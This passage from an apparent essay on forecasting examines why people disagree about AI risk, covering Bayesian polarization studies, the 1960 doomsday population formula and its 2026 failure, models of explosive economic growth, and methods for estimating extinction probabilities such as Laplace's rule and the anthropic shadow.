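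Suppose that clear evidence is right two thirds of the time, and that two people disagree about whether A or B is true. One gives A a 75 percent chance and the other gives it 25 percent. A clear sign of A moves them to 86 and 40 percent. They then see an ambiguous item, and each reads it as support for the side they already favor, so the first rises to 92 percent and the second falls back to 25. Another ambiguous item moves them to 96 and 14 percent. When clear evidence is this reliable, people can become permanently certain of opposite conclusions if more than a quarter of what they see is ambiguous.

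Someone who has to act immediately can sensibly act on the likelier interpretation, but it is a mistake to later treat that guess as an observation. Fryer and colleagues show that patient people can avoid this mistake by interpreting ambiguous evidence at random for a while, until they have learned enough to trust their judgment. Forecasters can avoid it more easily by writing down both what they saw and how they interpreted it.

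The three researchers tested the model online with 608 people. Participants stated their beliefs about whether humans cause global warming and whether the death penalty deters murder, then read six summaries of real research on each subject. They rated what each summary showed and then stated their beliefs again. Prior beliefs affected the ratings, and people with beliefs at opposite extremes rated the same summary about 0.8 standard deviations apart.

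The evidence that this pushed people's opinions further apart is weaker. The summaries were close to neutral on average, yet after reading them 23 percent of participants held more extreme beliefs about climate change and 31 percent about the death penalty. Some of this must be noise, because the figures include anyone who happened to choose a slightly more extreme number the second time. The overall spread of opinion widened significantly for climate change but not for the death penalty. People also seemed to exaggerate evidence that agreed with them but read contrary evidence fairly accurately. The model does not predict this asymmetry, though Fryer and colleagues warn that they may have had too few participants to be sure of it.

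### Biased reading and habits of mind

Psychologists have usually given a less charitable explanation. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it does not. Students picked out more flaws in the study they disliked, and the two camps' ratings of the same study differed by around 2.5 points on a 17-point scale. After reading one study, the camps generally shifted their views in the same direction. After reading both, supporters believed more strongly in deterrence than they had at the start, and opponents believed in it less.

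Lord and colleagues objected that the students used their slanted ratings to strengthen the belief that had justified the slant. They did not object to the harsh ratings themselves, since it is reasonable to be suspicious of a study that reports a miracle cure. Jern and colleagues answer that strengthening the belief can also be rational. Suppose Alice is 80 percent confident that the death penalty deters crime but thinks that most experts probably disagree with her. If the experts are wrong, she expects their biases to make a study's result no better than a coin toss, so a mistaken consensus could easily produce two conflicting studies. Using the paper's numbers, Alice's confidence should rise to about 88 percent after she sees such a pair. Bob, who holds the opposite beliefs, should fall from 20 percent to about 12. Nobody knows whether the students in 1979 thought anything like this.

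It is also unclear how often people behave as those students did. The original experiment was small and used only people with strong opinions. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues found that the amount of polarization depended on whether participants reported their own change of mind or researchers judged it from the participants' writing. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished between people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one and people who had been neutral and only formed a view. They called genuine polarization "real but infrequent".

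*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash* (Guess and Coppock, 2020), the largest of these follow-ups, repeated the death-penalty procedure with almost 700 people and varied which studies they read. Evidence against deterrence never significantly increased belief in it, among either moderates or people with extreme views. Among conservatives, each study that found against deterrence lowered that belief by about half a point on a seven-point scale. People who revise their beliefs in the same direction can still end up further apart, as the skeptic at 0.12 percent and the worried forecaster did. But backlash seems too rare to explain much of the disagreement about AI.

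Temperament may explain more of the disagreement. Fisher and Severini cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who attributes the difference between technological utopians and pessimists to disposition and mood. He says he worries because he is "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini also describe a religious strand in the optimism. Kurzweil calls the Singularity humanity's destiny, and when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." Critics have long accused him of preaching. Andreessen dismisses pessimists as naive or self-interested.

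Forecasters who have always expected either paradise or the apocalypse have a strong prior. It may be a bad one, but they can still update it correctly on new evidence. If they also use it to interpret each ambiguous new fact, however, they count it twice, as in Fryer's model. Diagnosing a forecaster's mood doesn't show whether the forecast is right, since a depressed person can be correct about a danger.

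### Telling rational divergence from bias

When two people's beliefs move further apart after they see the same evidence, that doesn't show that either is biased. The political scientist John Bullock (2009) goes further, writing that disagreement among partisans is "never clear evidence of bias". Fryer and colleagues concede something similar about their own experiment, since one can reconcile any change of belief with Bayes' rule by assuming suitable background beliefs. A useful test of bias has to either control those beliefs or not depend on them.

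To control what people believed at the start, Jern and colleagues showed 417 participants a chart of how common four imaginary diseases were, two in each of two classes. Participants judged which class a patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results. For some, the result that agreed with their judgment indicated a common disease and the other indicated a rare one, so they had good reason to dismiss the second result and become more certain. For others, the reverse was true, and they should have become less certain. A control group got results that named only the class.

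When the researchers reminded participants that the two tests could not both be right, 43 percent of those who should have become more certain did, compared with 22 percent in the control group. Of those who should have become less certain, 63 percent did, compared with 39 percent in the control group. Without the reminder, the most common response among people who should have become more certain was to become less certain. People's beliefs tended to shift as Bayes' rule required, but many individuals updated incorrectly.

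*Bayesian Polarization* (2025) examines which beliefs can diverge when people learn about several questions at once from public information. Bayesian learning can lead them to diverge permanently on every question taken individually. But it cannot explain permanent divergence both on whether all the answers lie at the bottom of their scales and on whether all lie at the top.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, uses a test that doesn't require knowing anyone's background beliefs. A standard Bayesian's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Forecaster A, for example, saw a 26 percent chance of rapid progress, which would raise A's probability of catastrophe to 58 percent, and a 74 percent chance of slower progress, which would lower it to 20 percent. The weighted average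 is about 30 percent, which is where A started. Someone who is sure they will be more worried about AI in a year should therefore be more worried already.

Dorst thinks people regularly fail this test, since they can often predict which way their opinions will shift. *Rational Polarization* argues that predictable shifts can be rational if, and only if, the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it is not obvious. Much of the evidence about AI is ambiguous in this way. If Dorst is right, a forecaster who fails the test has departed from the standard model but may not have made a mistake.

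A belief is harder to defend when every possible result strengthens it. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. A forecaster who takes an AI's bad behavior in tests as a sign of danger, and its good behavior as an equally strong sign of cunning, makes the same mistake. The same standard applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not count new breakthroughs against the normal-technology reading. If breakthroughs are no more likely under a rival view than under theirs, then a year without them is no more likely under theirs than under the rival, and they cannot count such a year in their favor.

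## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three researchers at the University of Illinois, presented a formula in *Doomsday* that matched estimates of the world's population over two thousand years. According to the formula, the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, so this is one of the few long-range forecasts of catastrophe that anyone can check against the outcome. Forecasts of an economic or technological singularity, including one for around 2047, use the same mathematics.

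### A growth rate that rises with population

A population that grows at a constant rate grows exponentially, and its doubling time never changes. At 2 percent a year it doubles about every 35 years, whether it starts with a thousand people or a billion, and it never becomes infinite. Biologists usually assume that growth slows as crowding increases. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply quickly at first and then level off, which gives an S-shaped curve.

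Heinz von Foerster, a physicist, and his two students thought that people might be different. Flies mostly compete with one another, but people can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be better at the game, and its growth rate would rise with its size. The researchers set the growth rate equal to a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants, so that

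dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

Collecting the terms in N on one side and integrating gives

N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t),

where t₀ is a date that depends on the population at some known time. The right side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t₀. The left side can be zero only if N is infinite. Rearranging gives the formula

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

in which K stands for (k/a₀)^k. This is hyperbolic growth, and mathematicians call the point where it becomes infinite a singularity. The growth rate at any moment is k/(t₀ − t), so it depends only on k and the time left.

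The population doubles whenever the time left shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/k), so each doubling uses up the same share of the time left, 1 − 2^(−1/k). If k is 1, that share is one half. With a century to go, the next doubling would then take 50 years and the ones after it 25 and 12.5, so infinitely many doublings would fit into the century.

### Fitting the curve

To estimate the constants, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 independent estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day. The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, and the estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. With k so close to 1, the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people. By the article's own equations, each doubling should take 0.50 of the time left before t₀, but the article appears to print 0.445.

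The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years, so the exact day was obviously a joke. But the researchers defended the approximate date. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, while they had to extend the record by only 4 percent.

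They also ran the formula backwards. It gave a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago, but it put the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They concluded that the formula fails in the remote past, where its assumption about communication loses its meaning. It fails just as clearly close to the predicted date. One day before, it gives about 62 trillion people, with roughly two square meters of land each, and one hour before, it gives ten people per square meter.

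### Optimists and pessimists on the same curve

The researchers hoped to intensify a dispute about population control. As they described it, optimists welcomed the population explosion because it brought them more customers for baby goods, more voters or more souls, and they trusted technology to keep everyone fed. Pessimists thought people would exhaust natural resources and poison the biosphere.

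Von Foerster and colleagues agreed with the optimists that the food supply would keep up with population. The population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, so technology had evidently kept up for a hundred generations, and they saw no reason it should fail in the next three. But with no famine to slow the growth, our great-great-grandchildren would not starve, they wrote, but would "be squeezed to death". They called the pessimists "Malthusians by profession", after the economist who had warned that population would outrun food, and the optimists "Malthusians at heart", because even an optimist had to hope that something would eventually stop the curve.

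They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding the population at a chosen level, as a thermostat does with temperature. This would have required cutting the birth rate by about half, perhaps by taxing families with more than two children. *Time* magazine understood their article as a warning. *Time*'s *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) told readers that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

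Many others took it more literally, as the historian Alan MacEachern describes in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the researchers defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography then cited the equation for decades, usually at face value. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary, although the original paper had assumed that food would not be the problem.

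### What the population did

The table compares the formula with the actual population. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) lists several of the actual figures as milestones.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Annual growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.0% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
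| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 3.6% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |

For about three decades the formula, if anything, underestimated world population. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists the later articles on the subject in *Science*, including his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population didn't fall behind the curve until around 1993.

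By then the assumption behind the formula had been wrong for about 25 years. According to International Business Times UK's *End of the World Prediction*, the growth rate peaked at roughly 2.3 percent in 1963, though other estimates put the peak slightly lower and a few years later. The formula required only about 1.6 percent at the time, so the population rose above its prediction. The required rate passed 2 percent around 1977, when the actual rate was already falling, but the population stayed above the prediction until the 1990s. Anyone checking the total population in 1987 would have thought the formula was doing well, while checking the growth rate would have revealed the problem much earlier.

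Demographers mostly trace the slowdown to the same change that had caused the growth, which was that more children survived. Dean Spears told Popular Science that more were surviving thanks to sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease, and that people had not been having many more children. Death rates can fall only so far, and parents who expect their children to live tend to have fewer. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026), a Czech television report from the day itself, adds family planning, contraception, women's education and the move to cities. In surveys, people nearly everywhere now say they want about two children. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev remarks in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that people had evidently installed the peoplo-stat themselves.

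The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the forecast in *Science* in October 2026. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he found no fault with the mathematics and noted that the formula had outperformed conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s. He thought the researchers had mistakenly treated temporary demographic conditions as a universal law. Someone in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

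Birchenall also calculated that if the whole world's population shrank like Japan's, by 0.77 percent a year, nobody would be left on 5 May 3108. A constant decline at that rate would still leave about two million people, so the date must depend on some further assumption. He meant to show that people who now fear depopulation are also treating a birth rate as permanent. He extended the warning to AI, where he thinks current progress may be real and important without inevitably leading to endless acceleration.

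When 13 November came, most commentators treated the forecast as a curiosity, and the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna had scheduled a doomsday conference for the day. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) attributes the failure to an assumption of exponential growth, but the formula was unusual because its growth was faster than exponential. Exponential growth from 1960 at 1.5 percent, the rate the formula required for that year, would have produced about 7.5 billion people by 2026, close to the actual 8.3 billion.

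### From people to ideas and output

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave hyperbolic growth a firmer theoretical basis. He assumed that each person has some chance of a useful idea that everyone else can copy, so the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to the population, P. He also assumed that land is limited, so output is AP^α with α below 1, and that people have more children whenever their income rises above subsistence. Income per person then stays fixed, which requires A to grow 1 − α times as fast as P. The growth rate of P is therefore also proportional to P, which is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1.

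Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that Kremer estimated the exponent on population in the growth rate at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. The corresponding figure from 1960 is 1/k, or about 1.01. Kremer's theory also helps explain the later failure. Once people stopped having more children as they grew richer, there was no longer a reason for population growth to accelerate.

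In 2000, Robin Hanson instead modeled two million years of economic output as a sum of exponential curves, each with its own constant growth rate. A faster curve may start too small to notice, but it eventually overtakes the slower ones, as farming overtook hunting and industry overtook farming. Hanson used the spacing of these transitions to project another growth mode, in which the economy would double in days. A sum of a few exponentials never becomes infinite, although an endless series of ever faster modes would.

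The steady growth of the last century is evidence against Kremer's smooth acceleration. It fits Hanson's account, in which growth stays steady until the next mode begins, but it also fits the view that no further mode will come, so it does little to help us choose between those two.

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, included chance in his model of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The growth rate in his model has a part that rises with output, a constant part for wear and decay, and a random shock at every instant, so a plague or a lucky invention can affect all later output. He estimated that the part tied to output is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so it increases by nearly half each time output doubles.

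*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) simulates history twenty times from 10,000 BCE. In one run output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE. Roodman had hoped that including randomness would make infinite output possible rather than nearly certain. But when the model starts from actual output in 2019, it gives a median date of 2047 for infinity, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that infinity never comes. That probability assumes the model's structure is right, which is the main thing in doubt.

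Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and then predicting the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Growth in the nineteenth century seems to have departed from the earlier pattern, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier data would lead one to expect.

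### Why growth might accelerate at all

Roodman points out that accelerating growth follows quite naturally from standard economics, so the case for it doesn't rest on curve fitting alone. In a simple example, an economy has one unit each of labor, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In one generation people reinvest enough to double every input. Doubling the labor, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment in the next generation is four times as large, so each input grows from 2 to 6 and output becomes 6 × 6, or 36. A generation later, each input reaches 42 and output is 42 × 42, or 1,764.

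Economists traditionally avoided this result by assuming that technology and labor grow at fixed rates regardless of output. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for such a model, joked that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually exceed any bound and another to say it will do so before Christmas. Roodman replies that these models produce steady growth only because economists assume it. If all inputs depend on output, growth in his equations almost never stays constant. He ran two simulations, starting machines, skills and technology at 0.03117 units in the first and 0.03107 in the second. The first economy stagnated for a long time and then exploded around 1800, while the second stayed poor.

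### Bad data and harder ideas

The ancient part of the record is weak. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Early output figures are therefore mostly population estimates converted to dollars, and are not independent evidence for the same curve. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, has argued that such data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few separate jumps.

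Even the population curve may fit a much shorter period than its authors thought. Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted it with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found slow exponential growth at first, then gradual acceleration, and a hyperbola only from about 1700, when he thinks fossil fuels began to matter. Ediev finds a good fit only from about 1600. If they are right, the formula describes a few exceptional centuries and would have been little use for forecasting in Charlemagne's time. Yakovenko's hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030, but he finds that the population is already departing from it and will peak around that year. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

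Thorstad objects to the assumption that growth can keep accelerating. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies spent enough to offset an eighteenfold drop in research productivity.

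Thorstad criticizes forecasts of growth in machine intelligence, which can be much steeper than Roodman's. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad cites the 1960 formula as a warning against extending a period of rapid growth by many orders of magnitude. He treats milder claims about the economy separately and thinks they deserve serious consideration, though he calls them highly contentious.

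### Turning money into researchers

Economic growth can accelerate even if research has diminishing returns. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson writes that in the most plausible theories of innovation, ideas get harder to find and the population has to grow exponentially just to keep economic growth steady. These theories fit the lack of acceleration since about 1880, but they also imply that growth can accelerate again if more output leads to more people.

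AI might restore that link without more people. No government can turn a billion dollars into thousands of additional scientists within a year, but if AI systems can do research, anyone with the money can run more of them. The extra research would raise output, which would pay for still more research.

Whether this is enough depends on two numbers. Let β be the percentage by which research effort has to grow to improve technology by 1 percent in the long run. Let σ be the share of production that comes from inputs that people can buy more of as output rises. An extra 1 percent of output then returns σ percent through those inputs and 1/β percent through better technology. Growth accelerates if the total exceeds what went in, that is, if

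σ + 1/β > 1.

Roodman adapts a well-known pessimistic study of American research to his model and gets a β of about 4. In his example economy, machines, people and skills each account for 0.3 of production, and natural resources account for the remaining 0.1. If money can buy more machines but not more people or skills, σ is 0.3 and σ + 1/β is 0.55, so growth does not accelerate. If AI can replace both people and skills, σ is 0.9 and the sum is 1.15, so growth accelerates. With β at 4, AI and machines together must account for more than three quarters of production for growth to accelerate.

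Whether the economy will pass that threshold is a central disagreement between people who expect explosive growth and many who accept the normal-technology reading, who expect human bottlenecks to last for decades. The calculation may also overstate AI's effect on growth because it holds each input's share fixed. An input that stays scarce while everything else becomes abundant can end up with a larger share. β might also rise as the easy ideas run out, so an economy that passed the threshold could fall below it again before growing very much.

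### What an infinite value tells a forecaster

Nothing people can count or produce becomes infinite, so a formula that reaches infinity on a certain date must stop being accurate before then. But a forecaster can't tell from the infinity which assumption will fail, when it will fail, or whether the failure will be welcome. The population formula depended on people having more children as they became better able to support them. This stopped being true in the 1960s, when the population was only a little over 3 billion, and the change was a relief.

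The choice of formula can also produce the infinity. The demographer Ronald Lee, whose work Kremer adapted, used equations in which population and technology can grow faster and faster forever without becoming infinite on any date. Over a limited stretch of rough data, such a curve may look much like a hyperbola. A good hyperbolic fit therefore makes past acceleration seem like stronger evidence for a singularity than it is. Past acceleration is even weaker evidence that a singularity will occur in a particular year.

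Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who also fitted hyperbolic curves to long-run data, write in a passage Roodman quotes that singularities do not occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". This was correct for population, since the fall in birth rates was one of the largest social changes of the century. But a change of regime may be a catastrophe, a post-human transformation, or a gradual slowdown like the one in population growth.

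Roodman takes infinity as a sign of instability. Real innovations take time to spread, which is enough to prevent an infinite value but not an enormous one. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a new economic explosion. He also added natural resources to his model, which sunlight slowly replenishes and economic activity uses up. The model economy then took off about a thousand years earlier, exhausted its resources and collapsed. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because his equations do not let people change their behavior when they see trouble coming, as parents did after 1960.

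Four days after the date passed, Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, compared today's predictions of AI doom with the population alarms of the 1960s and 1970s. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) argues that charts and simulations lend such prophecies an "illusory objectivity". The comparison is fair to anyone who argues only by extending a curve, including people who expect it to end in a golden age. It is less damaging to Joy's fear of self-replicating machines or Vinge's doubts about confining a superior mind, because those arguments assume only that technology will become powerful enough, whether or not growth follows a hyperbola.

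## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Joy's fear of self-replicating machines may be justified, but nobody can derive a probability from it. Humanity has never gone extinct or turned into something else, so there is no base rate. Forecasters can still estimate the probability in several ways, but each can give a reassuring or an alarming answer, depending on choices the forecaster makes before looking at the historical record.

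### Laplace's rule of succession

The oldest method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. If an event has not happened in n trials, his rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it will happen on the next trial.

The rule follows from two assumptions. The event has the same unknown chance p of happening in each trial, and before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. The probability of n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n, so each one shifts weight toward small values of p. After n of them, the weight on each value is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, and the average value of p is

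∫₀¹ p (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2).

In effect, the rule adds two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not.

Suppose the event is human extinction and each year is a trial. If we count the 81 years since nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, the rule gives 1/83, or about 1.2 percent, for the next year. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, and counting all those years gives 1/200,002, or about 0.0005 percent. Over the next hundred years, the two counts imply risks of 55 percent and 0.05 percent. The rule also gives transformation the same probability as catastrophe, 1.2 percent for the next year when counting from 1945, because no post-human transformation has happened since then either.

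Tom Davidson argues in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* that the count should begin when the event becomes much more likely. The Gherkin, a London tower finished in 2003, could not have collapsed in 1990, so that year is no evidence that it is safe. By this standard, most of the 200,000 years are irrelevant to nuclear war, but 1945 isn't an obvious starting point for a danger from AI. Someone who started with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would count four years without extinction and estimate a 17 percent chance of extinction in the next year.

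Davidson's main objection explains why that answer is absurd. When n is 0, the rule gives a 50 percent chance that nuclear war would break out in the first year after a second country had the bomb, and the same chance that the Gherkin would fall down in its first year. People already had good reasons to think otherwise. Davidson would replace 1/(n + 2) with 1/(n + M + 2), choosing M so that the first year gets a sensible probability. In a longer report for Open Philanthropy on when AI might match human abilities, he chooses M using common sense and reference classes. If extinction had a 1 in 1,000 chance in the first year after 1945, 81 years without it lower the estimate only to 1 in 1,081.

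The answer can also depend on how the forecaster divides time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade if the past decade counts as one trial, and 10 in 21 if it counts as ten yearly trials. The answer approaches one half as the divisions get finer. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that gives the same answer in any unit of time: after T quiet years, the chance of t more quiet years is 1/(1 + t/T). With T at 81, the chance of the event in the next year is still 1.2 percent, so the formula removes the inconsistency without lowering the estimate.

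There is also more than one way to represent ignorance about p. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* that the statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended a different starting assumption, with extra weight on values of p near 0 and 1. It gives about half of Laplace's answer. This disagreement is odd if both assumptions express ignorance.

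The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a larger change in 1932. He was willing to start with even odds that an unbroken pattern is a law with no exceptions (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). For extinction, this means even odds that it cannot happen. After n years without extinction, the chance that extinction is possible falls to 1/(n + 2), and the chance that it happens next year is 1/(n + 2)². The table shows the results of all these assumptions for the same 81 years.

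| Starting assumption | Next year | Next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| The future will match the observed frequency | 0% | 0% |
| Haldane: even odds that the event is impossible | 0.015% | 0.7% |
| Davidson's formula, with 1 in 1,000 for the first year | 0.09% | 8% |
| Jeffreys: extra weight on very low and very high chances | 0.6% | 33% |
| Laplace: every chance equally likely | 1.2% | 55% |

Haldane's assumption of even odds that an event can never happen is reasonable for some dangers, such as microscopic machines consuming the biosphere, which physics may forbid. It would be a strange assumption to make about human extinction, since nearly every earlier species has gone extinct.

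Laplace knew that his rule left out a great deal. He counted 1,826,213 mornings in 5,000 years of history and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again, but he added that anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons would give incomparably higher odds. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives an example in which the rule misjudges danger: a ten-year-old child has an 11/12 chance of living another year, and an 80-year-old man has an 81/82 chance. The rule fails here because it assumes a constant probability, while the chance of death changes with age. Technology also changes, so decades without a catastrophe from machines too weak to cause one are poor evidence about stronger machines.

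### The survival record

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use humanity's long survival to rule out high rates of extinction from natural causes, without estimating the rate itself. If the species faces a constant extinction rate of μ a year, its chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, they would have had a one-in-ten chance, so the true rate is probably below that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

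This method doesn't require a list of hazards, so the bound covers asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural dangers that no one has thought of. The bound also agrees with other evidence. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species. The median hominin species left fossils over a span of about 620,000 years. People also survived the largest volcanic eruption of the past 2 million years, which happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa seem to have thrived both before and after it. The bound can therefore hold even though a recent study found that very large eruptions happen about every 17,000 years, which had seemed to contradict it.

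The bound applies only to risks that have stayed constant or declined. Humans have survived for 200,000 years, but only the last few decades included nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say the record cannot rule out much higher risks from modern sources. Even natural hazards may have become more dangerous. Travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for an attack and retaliate.

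They do use the bound to compare old dangers with new ones. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end in human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious bound on all natural risks combined. This calculation is rough, because the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption and Kennedy's odds were a guess, but it shows that even a small chance of extinction per war would be enough to make nuclear weapons more dangerous than natural risks.

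Humans are hard to kill off completely. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. This is some reassurance about extinction, but less about the risk of an existential catastrophe that leaves survivors. Humanity's survival for two hundred thousand years provides little evidence about that risk, because for most of that time there was no advanced civilization to lose.

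### The anthropic shadow

Anyone who studies humanity's past belongs to a species that survived it. This may produce an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain histories leave anyone alive to observe them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record therefore makes deadly events look rarer than they are, and calls the hidden part of history the anthropic shadow. For example, no one could find the crater of a 100-kilometer asteroid that struck Earth within the last million years, because such an impact would have left nobody to look for it.

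Their simplest model has a single possible disaster, such as a supervolcanic eruption, which happens in a given period with probability P. If it happens, humans survive with probability Q. Among the histories in which humans survive, the share containing an eruption is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The true probability, P, is 5.5 times as high, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that someone relying on the record would underestimate the danger by that factor. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and they say the record then deserves no confidence. They expect the bias to affect estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares, wherever the evidence comes mainly from Earth. The Moon keeps its craters much longer than Earth does, so they could in theory provide a check on the asteroid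 estimates, but scientists cannot yet date enough of these craters precisely.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks this is a mistake. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he agrees that survivors of a dangerous past will tend to find few eruptions in it. But survival is also evidence that the past was not very dangerous, and he shows that the two effects cancel.

Suppose 1,000 planets have a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption in each period, and another 1,000 have a 1 in 11 chance. On both kinds, life survives an eruption one time in ten. After eleven periods, life remains on only one or two of the dangerous planets but on about 390 of the milder ones. The few survivors on dangerous planets typically find about one eruption in eleven periods, which understates the true chance by a factor of 5.5. Yet life remains on so many more mild planets that a survivor who finds exactly one eruption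 is about 72 times as likely to be on a mild planet as on a dangerous one, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true chance.

This count treats being alive as ordinary evidence, which some philosophers would object to. Thomas answers with a story about two people. Jack lives on Earth and could not have existed if an eruption had ended life there. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no such danger, and studies Earth's history. She could have discovered a dead planet, so her own survival does not bias her evidence, and she should take the observed frequency at face value. Jack knows everything relevant that Jill knows. He could not have had different evidence, but Thomas sees no reason why this should change what his actual evidence supports. Thomas admits that the argument depends on a contested view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. *Against Anthropic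 Shadow*, an earlier online essay, also concluded that the simple method was probably fine, but expressed concern that so many clever people believed otherwise.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the possible bias could affect their bound. If the ability to study the past arises by chance, even very slowly, the one-in-a-million bound rises by a factor of only about 1.2. A species with a high extinction rate that survived by luck would usually have developed science early, so it would look back on a short history. The record is uninformative only if science takes a nearly fixed time of around 200,000 years to appear, which they consider implausible. Thomas thinks the bound holds even then, since humans surviving such a long development is a sign of a low extinction rate. For natural risks, the dispute therefore matters less than one would expect from the factor of 5.5.

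### Nuclear near misses

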